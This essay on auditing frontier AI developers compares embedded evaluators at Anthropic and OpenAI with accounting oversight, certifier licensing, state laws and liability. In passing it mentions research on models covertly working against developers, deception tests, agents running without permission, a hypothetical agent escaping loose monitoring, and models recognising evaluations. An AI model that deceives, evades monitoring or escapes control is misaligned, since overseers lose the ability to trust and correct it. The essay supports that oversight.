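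Replacing the whole firm has drawbacks as a remedy, because a new auditor has to learn the business. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, but found no increase in long relationships. Italy has made listed companies change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms there charged 16 percent less than their predecessors but spent about 17 percent more hours than normal, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower for the first three years.

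Changing the individuals inside the firm seems to work better. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years. China has a similar rule, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors there corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. A departing partner has a reason to fix errors before a successor reads the files.

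An AI certifier could do the same with a team of six by replacing the two longest-serving members every year. Nobody would stay more than three years, and after each change four of the six would already know the developer's systems. In accounting, the better evidence favours rotating staff this way rather than changing firms, though nobody has tested it in AI.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

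AI evaluation already has several of the ties that accounting rules try to limit. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team also has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

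METR charges no fee that could influence it. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use, which would be expensive to buy.

Under a different arrangement, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than 13 times CAISI's current budget.

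Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's clients, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on them. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. An accounting firm in that position would probably have to give up the audit, because SEC rules forbid most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client.

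Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not obviously meet this standard.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company, each on an agreed question. Besides METR, they are:

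- **Apollo Research**, which will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers;
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour;
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

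The table compares the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | Payment | Scope and access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, but free model use | Employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Model tests and safeguards; details still under discussion | No settled standard |
| METR at OpenAI | None, but free model use | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delay |
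| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

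(In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task.)

The rule on internal-only models seriously limits what Transluce can publish. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and under these terms Transluce could not publish its findings about such a model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to managers but does not inform the public.

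OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. According to NPR, if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under these rules, an employee who thought managers were hiding a problem would probably stay silent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

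Goodfire is hardly an auditor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a certifier that its client might buy for billions has a far larger conflict of interest than one that only collects fees.

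### The price of access

An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access to a developer's models. In the inequality for a certifier's incentives, lost access has the same role as lost fees, and it may be worse for an organization that exists only to study frontier models.

From February to March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

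METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, the evaluator finds a serious problem at three, and two of those three withdraw. The public report would then cover eight companies and describe a problem at one, so readers would put the rate at 12.5 percent instead of 30 percent.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The last point is the most important, because METR would have no right to continue the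 arrangement even if it had more staff and fewer social ties.

But METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May 2026 METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on the risks of automated research did not support Anthropic's conclusion. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither report shows what METR would do if it thought a profitable model was too dangerous to keep.

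### A small pool of experts

Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or know someone who does. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies but does not sell audits. *Fortune* reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and that its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers.

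Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32 percent of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. These donations could make Transluce reluctant to criticize Anthropic, and could also lead people to suspect it of being too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Transluce discloses money from both a developer and its competitors, so readers can judge both possibilities.

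Shares are a more direct problem. A former employee who holds $5 million of stock in a developer would lose $100,000 if an honest but unfavorable report lowered its value by 2 percent. He may not be able to remove the conflict by selling, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Transluce recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, a spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in that developer.

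A complete ban on former employees and shareholders would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. Recusal would lose less of this expertise, because with five developers, someone with ties to one could still assess the other four. But a shareholder in one developer may gain from a bad report on another. A certifier could let such people do technical work but not decide the verdict.

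### Independence rules and assurance levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and suggest exploring ways to make auditors' pay less dependent on the companies they audit.

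Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. METR's access at Anthropic is probably a step towards the second level. But a high level is little evidence of independence, because an auditor with excellent access, such as Andersen had, may still hesitate to publish what it finds.

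The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's policy, designed to meet that requirement, still allows it to take money from developers, within limits and with disclosure. AEF-1 therefore does more to reveal conflicts than to prevent them. That may be reasonable for a young field, but a law that made developers depend on a certificate would need firmer rules.

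### What insiders can learn

The best reply to all these worries is that an outsider would miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the argument, but the facts support it.

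METR's work on Anthropic is one example. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, which contained details no outsider could have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

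In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened and list kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, objects to this sort of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, and thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" while companies seldom make claims precise enough to check.

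A close relationship between evaluator and developer seems worth its risks if someone outside the developer can read the evaluator's findings and the developer cannot freely end the evaluator's access. The July version of the FRONTIER Act meets both conditions fairly well, because the IVO's report would go straight to the Under Secretary and a developer could be fined for denying the IVO access. With a right of access, certifiers would no longer have to bargain for entry. They would still need some goodwill from the developer's staff, because an engineer can answer a certifier's question without mentioning the log file that would have prompted a better one.

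## Licensing and inspecting the certifiers

Conflict-of-interest rules have little force unless someone can catch and punish certifiers that break them. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and could revoke their licences.

### Applying for a licence

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organization that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan that sets out:

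- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge a developer;
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The bill requires an applicant to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to the Under Secretary, but does not define independence. A lenient official could accept both Accenture and Transluce, while a strict one might reject Accenture because it does business with Anthropic, and perhaps Transluce because it has received donations from employees of AI companies.

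The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure that frontier models assessed by the IVO achieve acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. No plan could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend changes but only the developer can make them. Officials would probably ask instead whether the plan's methods are likely to detect inadequate safeguards. That is also hard to judge while there is no agreed way to build reliable AI evaluations.

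Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. The panels would draw on the same small pool of people as the IVOs, so some members would be judging friends or competitors. The bill would allow subcontracting, which makes it easier for new certifiers to enter the market. An applicant with no biologists could hire a specialist laboratory for the biological part of an assessment. The laboratory would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the IVO would remain responsible for its work.

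### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, or did not in the past.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
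- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill's section on assessments.

An IVO that verified an inadequately protected model can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer monitors its internal agents too loosely, and recommends a $30 million system. If the developer does nothing and an agent escapes in June, the IVO keeps its licence. But if the developer offers a $3 million fix, the IVO signs an opinion that the fix is adequate, and the agent still escapes, the IVO loses its defence because the developer did what the IVO had accepted. The exception therefore gives an IVO a good reason to hold firm when a developer bargains over corrections.

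It also gives an IVO a reason to flag every weakness, however minor. A report that lists 60 weaknesses protects the IVO better than one that lists only the four that matter, but it is less useful to everyone else. The IVO must recommend an adequate correction for each weakness, which limits this somewhat because writing 60 serious recommendations takes a lot of work.

Revocation is mandatory only once the Under Secretary has made one of these findings, so an official who wants to avoid the consequences can decline to make the finding. This might happen with the ground on obsolete methods. If a new generation of models could recognize every IVO's tests, the Under Secretary would have to either revoke every licence at once or decide that the methods were not yet obsolete.

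Penalties milder than revocation would help. The June draft would have let CAISI suspend or otherwise discipline an IVO, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on the same subject. The July text mentions only revocation, though the Under Secretary could try to add lesser penalties by regulation. The fines in the assessment section apply to developers, and the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits, so an IVO has little to lose under the bill except its licence.

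### Checking an IVO's work

The Under Secretary could also inspect an IVO's files, which is cheaper than ordering a back-check of its findings. IVOs and developers must keep each unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. An inspector could use the file to check whether the IVO ran the tests it described, followed up on odd results and had evidence for its conclusions.

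Both are optional, and the bill provides no schedule or dedicated money for either. The fees that large developers would pay cover only the cost of their registration, so inspections of IVOs would depend on what Congress appropriated each year.

The yearly report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would cover threats to the IVOs' independence, the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and any barriers to new ones. This could warn Congress that the market was too small, but the GAO would not inspect individual assessments. Its first report would also come too early to be of much use, because the licensing rules could take half of the year before it is due and there might be hardly any IVOs to study.

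### Whether revocation is credible

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing a California auditing bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups had an interest in saying so, but few organizations could assess a frontier developer today, so closing one would leave developers with few alternatives.

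Suppose three IVOs employ 150 assessors in total, 30 for each of five developers, and the Under Secretary revokes the licence of an IVO with two clients. The other two IVOs would have to cover all five developers with their 90 assessors, 18 for each, until they hired more. Many of the recruits would come from the IVO that lost its licence.

The two developers could also face fines of up to $1 million a day while they looked for another IVO, because the bill requires them to retain a licensed one and has no express grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence. They would therefore have good reason to lobby for their certifier to keep its licence. The problem is worst at the beginning, because all very large developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence being issued, even if only one organization has qualified by then.

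An IVO that knows all this will take the threat of revocation less seriously. In the inequality for a certifier's incentives, regular back-checks raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 40 percent. But if the Under Secretary would revoke a licence in only one of every four cases of exposure, a lenient IVO's chance of losing its licence is back to 10 percent.

Accounting has had the same problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large audit firms from five to four. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes with fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they feared another collapse like Andersen's. Regulators are bolder with smaller firms. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, which audited hundreds of small public companies, for what it called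 massive fraud. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they had plenty to choose from.

A regulator can act even against a very large firm. In 2006, Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four biggest auditors, from most of its audit work for two months because some of its accountants had helped the cosmetics company Kanebo falsify its accounts. PricewaterhouseCoopers, ChuoAoyama's network, set up a new Japanese firm that could take on clients. ChuoAoyama lost many of its clients and closed the following year, so a penalty meant to last two months ended up destroying the firm. The suspension was feasible partly because the clients had somewhere else to go.

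An AI regulator could prepare for revoking an IVO's license by requiring IVOs to keep files that a successor could take over, and by giving developers a few months to find a new IVO. It could also bar the individual who signed a false report, or stop an IVO from taking new clients. Officials would use these penalties more readily than revocation, so IVOs would have more reason to fear them.

### The audit regulator's inspections

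The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is probably the closest American model for supervising certifiers, because it inspects private firms paid by the clients they audit. Until 2002, large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. About a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced that its rival Deloitte had reviewed and approved its quality controls. Hadfield expects competing AI certifiers to expose one another's failures, but the accounting firms rarely did.

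Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It is a private nonprofit body whose members the SEC appoints, and fees from public companies and securities brokers provide most of its money. An accounting firm must register with it to audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. An inspection works roughly as follows:

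1. The board selects some of the firm's completed audits, mostly those it considers risky and a few at random.
2. It tells the firm which audits it has chosen, usually not long before the inspectors start work.
3. Inspectors read the working papers for the most difficult parts of each audit and question the people who did the work.
4. They send written comments on apparent failures, and the firm replies.
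5. The board publishes a report on audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients.
6. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

The secrecy in the last step gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but it hides the problems from investors for a year. The board can also fine firms, bar individuals and revoke registrations. It has revoked the registrations of many small firms, but has never revoked the registration of any of the four largest firms in the United States.

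In the 2024 inspections, inspectors found failures serious enough for the published list in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. The rate at the four largest firms was 20 percent. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because the board looks for risky audits to inspect. A listed failure means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, though they may still have been correct.

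### What inspections did to audits

Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, because every firm in the United States that audits listed companies is subject to inspection. Some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes it less likely that these auditors had always been better. Countries that blocked inspections may still have differed in other ways that began to matter around the same time.

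DeFond and Lennox (2017) followed audit firms over time and tested how each responded when inspectors found more failures in its audits of clients' internal controls. The firms then gave more clients an adverse opinion on those controls. The increase included clients whose accounts were misstated at the time and who therefore deserved an adverse opinion, which suggests that the firms were not just being defensive. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors were doing more work.

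Oversight also reduces the number of certifiers. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those firms had done worse work on average than the ones that stayed, so investors mostly benefited from their exit. AI certification could not withstand a similar loss, because there are fewer than a dozen obvious candidates to become IVOs.

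Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that client-paid certifiers are stricter when they know they may be inspected. They tell us less about how large the effect would be for AI. Audit inspectors apply detailed professional standards that took decades to develop, and can say with some confidence that an auditor should have checked a particular invoice. Inspectors of IVOs would have far less developed standards to apply, at least at first.

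### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

KPMG did badly in the board's inspections in 2013 and 2014 and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had helped run the board's inspections of KPMG. He took confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year, and shared them with his new superiors. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG a few months later. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and was hoping for a job at KPMG, leaked her the inspection plans for the next two years.

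In 2016 KPMG staff used the leaked list to review the chosen audits again before the deadline for closing the files, so that inspectors would find fewer gaps. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner received a tip about her own audit and reported it. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed the people involved.

A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, KPMG's head of audit quality, in 2019, and several others pleaded guilty. KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG's auditors cheated on training exams. The firm kept its registration. The government dropped the criminal case in 2023, after an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws.

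The revolving door between inspectors and certifiers looks more dangerous than the one between certifiers and developers. An assessor who hopes for a job with a developer may go easy on that one client, but an inspector who leaks the list of planned inspections can undermine the check on a whole certification firm. The leak to KPMG also shows that the firm feared the inspections, since it would have had no reason to seek the list if the results did not matter.

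Secrecy would be even harder to keep for AI. Five developers with two reports each a year would produce only ten files, so an IVO could prepare all of them for inspection without any leak. That might be good if it led the IVO to do all ten assessments properly, but the KPMG staff improved their files after issuing their opinions. An IVO could not do the same if it had to deposit its complete file with the government on the day it signed its report. Congress could also make it a specific crime to leak inspection plans, and require inspectors to wait before joining an IVO or a developer. The licensing provisions of the July bill do not include such a waiting period.

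### The board in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. In July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had the board's chair, Erica Williams, step down. The board also postponed for a year a major new quality-control rule that accounting firms had found burdensome.

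In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman of the board, Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the accounting firm EY, along with three other new members. The SEC also approved a budget of about $362 million for the board, around 9 percent less than in 2025. These changes do not amount to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Critics had long argued that the board was expensive and duplicated the SEC's work, and a former auditor knows where auditors cut corners. But the board's independence from annual appropriations did not protect it from the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget.

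The Under Secretary for AI Security would have less protection than the PCAOB. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no separate board or dedicated income for supervising IVOs. A statutory duty to inspect every IVO each year would be harder for a future administration to abandon quietly than a discretionary power to inspect.

### Illinois: an audit duty without a register

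Several states have already passed laws on who may audit AI companies, and Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in requiring audits. California and New York already required large developers to disclose and report on their safety practices, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

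The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Its limits on the auditor's financial interests and on pay that depends on results are worded almost identically to those for the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit.

The audit provisions in Illinois's law do not create a licence or register for auditors or give anyone the power to disqualify a bad one, so an auditor who did careless work for one developer could do the same for another. The developer that hires the auditor is responsible for avoiding conflicts of interest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level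 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois officials would also find it hard to notice careless audits. The developer must give them a redacted report, and the audit provisions do not entitle them to the auditor's working papers. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. A developer that routed much of its safety work through its lawyers could leave both the auditor and the state with very little to examine.

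### California: a register without an audit duty

California did roughly the reverse. Some accounts from the summer of 2026 treated SB 813 as dead, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily changed version on September 9, along with a companion law, AB 1405. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the nation's first framework for outside assessment in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

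AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the enacted text, an auditor must supply its business details, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It does not have to pass an examination, so registration is closer to a directory entry than to a merit-based licence. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

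The conflict rules are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not:

- audit a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate systems or controls that it designed or operated for the client;
- assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit in the previous 12 months.

Individual assessors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that restriction. An assessor can therefore join the client as soon as they finish a favorable audit. This leaves the risk that Cornaggia and her co-authors found among credit analysts.

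The agency can remove an auditor from the register after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. It investigates when somebody complains, and the law protects employees of an audit firm who report misconduct. An insider exposed the KPMG scheme, which suggests that this protection is worth having. But nobody might complain about an audit that pleases both the auditor and the client, and the law does not provide for routine inspections. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

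The agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year, which could keep out small newcomers.

SB 813 adds a higher status for some auditors, the IVO, and requires the same agency to write criteria for designating them by January 2028. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, how it handles conflicts, and whether it depends on the assessed company for operations or management. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from that company if the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider failures such as conflicts of interest,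 poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The July FRONTIER text does not provide for suspension, which is a milder penalty than ending a designation.

An early version of the law was stricter in one respect. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the state attorney general would have designated certifiers for renewable three-year terms, so each would have had to justify its designation periodically. The enacted law sets no term and relies on yearly reports about methods, governance and funding.

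SB 813 does not require any company to use an IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits would be required or expected. Setting rules for auditors before forcing companies to hire them makes some sense, but few auditors will invest in qualifying if no company has to hire a qualified auditor.

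### Connecticut's limit of five

California's register is open to any number of auditors, but Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs, so officials there could realistically inspect every one each year. The cap also protects the first IVOs admitted, as Stigler would have predicted, because a better newcomer may have to wait for a vacancy. Officials could keep one place empty so that they have room for a replacement before removing an IVO.

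The table compares the Illinois and California laws with the July version of FRONTIER.

| Law | Who qualifies | Main conflicts barred | Who can remove a certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Applicants whose plan and independence satisfy the Under Secretary | Left to regulations | Under Secretary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anyone with demonstrated competence | Financial interest in either direction; pay that depends on results | Nobody named in the audit provisions |
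| California AB 1405 | Auditors that register | Impairing ties; auditing one's own work; recent employment by the client | Government Operations Agency, after notice |
| California SB 813 (IVOs) | Auditors that meet the agency's criteria | Pay that depends on results; the agency must also weigh dependence on the client | Government Operations Agency, under procedures due by 2028 |

The July version of FRONTIER could displace Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. Under Trahan's revision, which leaves stronger state laws in place, a certifier could hold a federal licence, a California designation and a place in Connecticut's pilot at the same time. Unless the governments shared inspection findings, it could lose one of these for bad work and keep working under the other two.

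## Liability and insurance when a certificate is wrong

Revoking a certifier's licence does not compensate people harmed by a model it wrongly passed. They could sue the certifier for careless work or the developer for the harm. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block most suits against the certifier but still allow suits against the developer. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have protected the developer.

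### The FRONTIER Act's immunity for certifiers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would bar anyone from suing an IVO, under federal or state law, over losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. The IVO would have this immunity if it held a licence at the time, regardless of how well it did the work.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A plaintiff would have to show that the IVO acted:

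- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
- in disregard of a risk so obvious and so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. If the IVO asks the court to dismiss the case, the plaintiff cannot demand its internal documents until the court rules, even though those documents are the most likely place to find proof of intent. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot have committed willful misconduct.

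Suppose an assessor skips a test of a model's hacking skills to save two weeks, and the model later shuts down hospital computers, killing 60 people and causing $3 billion in damage. The families would probably lose a lawsuit, because saving time is unlikely to count as a "wrongful purpose". The hospitals could not recover their property losses from the IVO even if they proved deliberate fraud, because the exception covers only death and injury.

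Oddly, the immunity also covers only disasters above the bill's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the same attack had killed 40 people and done $500 million in damage, the immunity would apparently not apply, so an IVO could face ordinary negligence claims over the smaller disaster but not the larger one.

It is unclear whether Trahan's revision keeps the immunity, which Hashim and colleagues do not discuss.

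### Whether anyone would certify without immunity

An IVO that earns $20 million a year from a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs billions. After such a disaster, victims would sue every company involved that could pay, and even a careful IVO would face years of legal bills. Large firms with other businesses to protect might refuse the work, while small firms might accept it because they could go bankrupt instead of paying. Liability would therefore not deter small firms much.

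Certifiers can respond to liability by refusing to let others use their certificates, as credit rating agencies did with their ratings in 2010. That July, the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected the agencies from liability when a bond's offering documents cited their ratings. The agencies then forbade issuers to cite their ratings in those documents. Sales of some asset-backed securities stalled within days, because SEC rules required issuers to disclose the ratings. The SEC's staff agreed not to enforce that requirement, first for six months and then indefinitely.

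But the agencies kept rating bonds and have survived large payouts. In 2015 S&P paid nearly $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings. Auditors also work without complete immunity. Germany caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary carelessness at €16 million per audit, and removes the cap for gross negligence or intent. A similar rule for IVOs would keep the risk small enough to insure while still making them pay heavily for recklessness.

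Complete immunity therefore seems to go further than necessary. It removes one of the main penalties for leniency, and the bill does not replace it with a fine. Unlike a lawsuit, a fine would not have to wait until somebody was hurt, because the government could impose it as soon as a back-check exposed a false certificate. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of a certifier's incentives, a $60 million fine on top of $100 million in lost fees would keep an IVO strict under regular back-checks, even if the developer had chosen that IVO.

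### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants that about 300,000 women around the world received. To sell implants in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier that a national government has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, the certifier in the Brumadinho case.

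TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system from 1997 and reviewed files that named a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff used the notice to hide evidence of the unapproved gel. The certifier checked procedures and files, but never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected.

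In March 2010 French health inspectors followed up on reports of ruptured implants and found the industrial silicone. PIP collapsed within weeks. In December 2011 the French government advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, and in 2013 a court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. PIP was bankrupt and could not compensate its victims, and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

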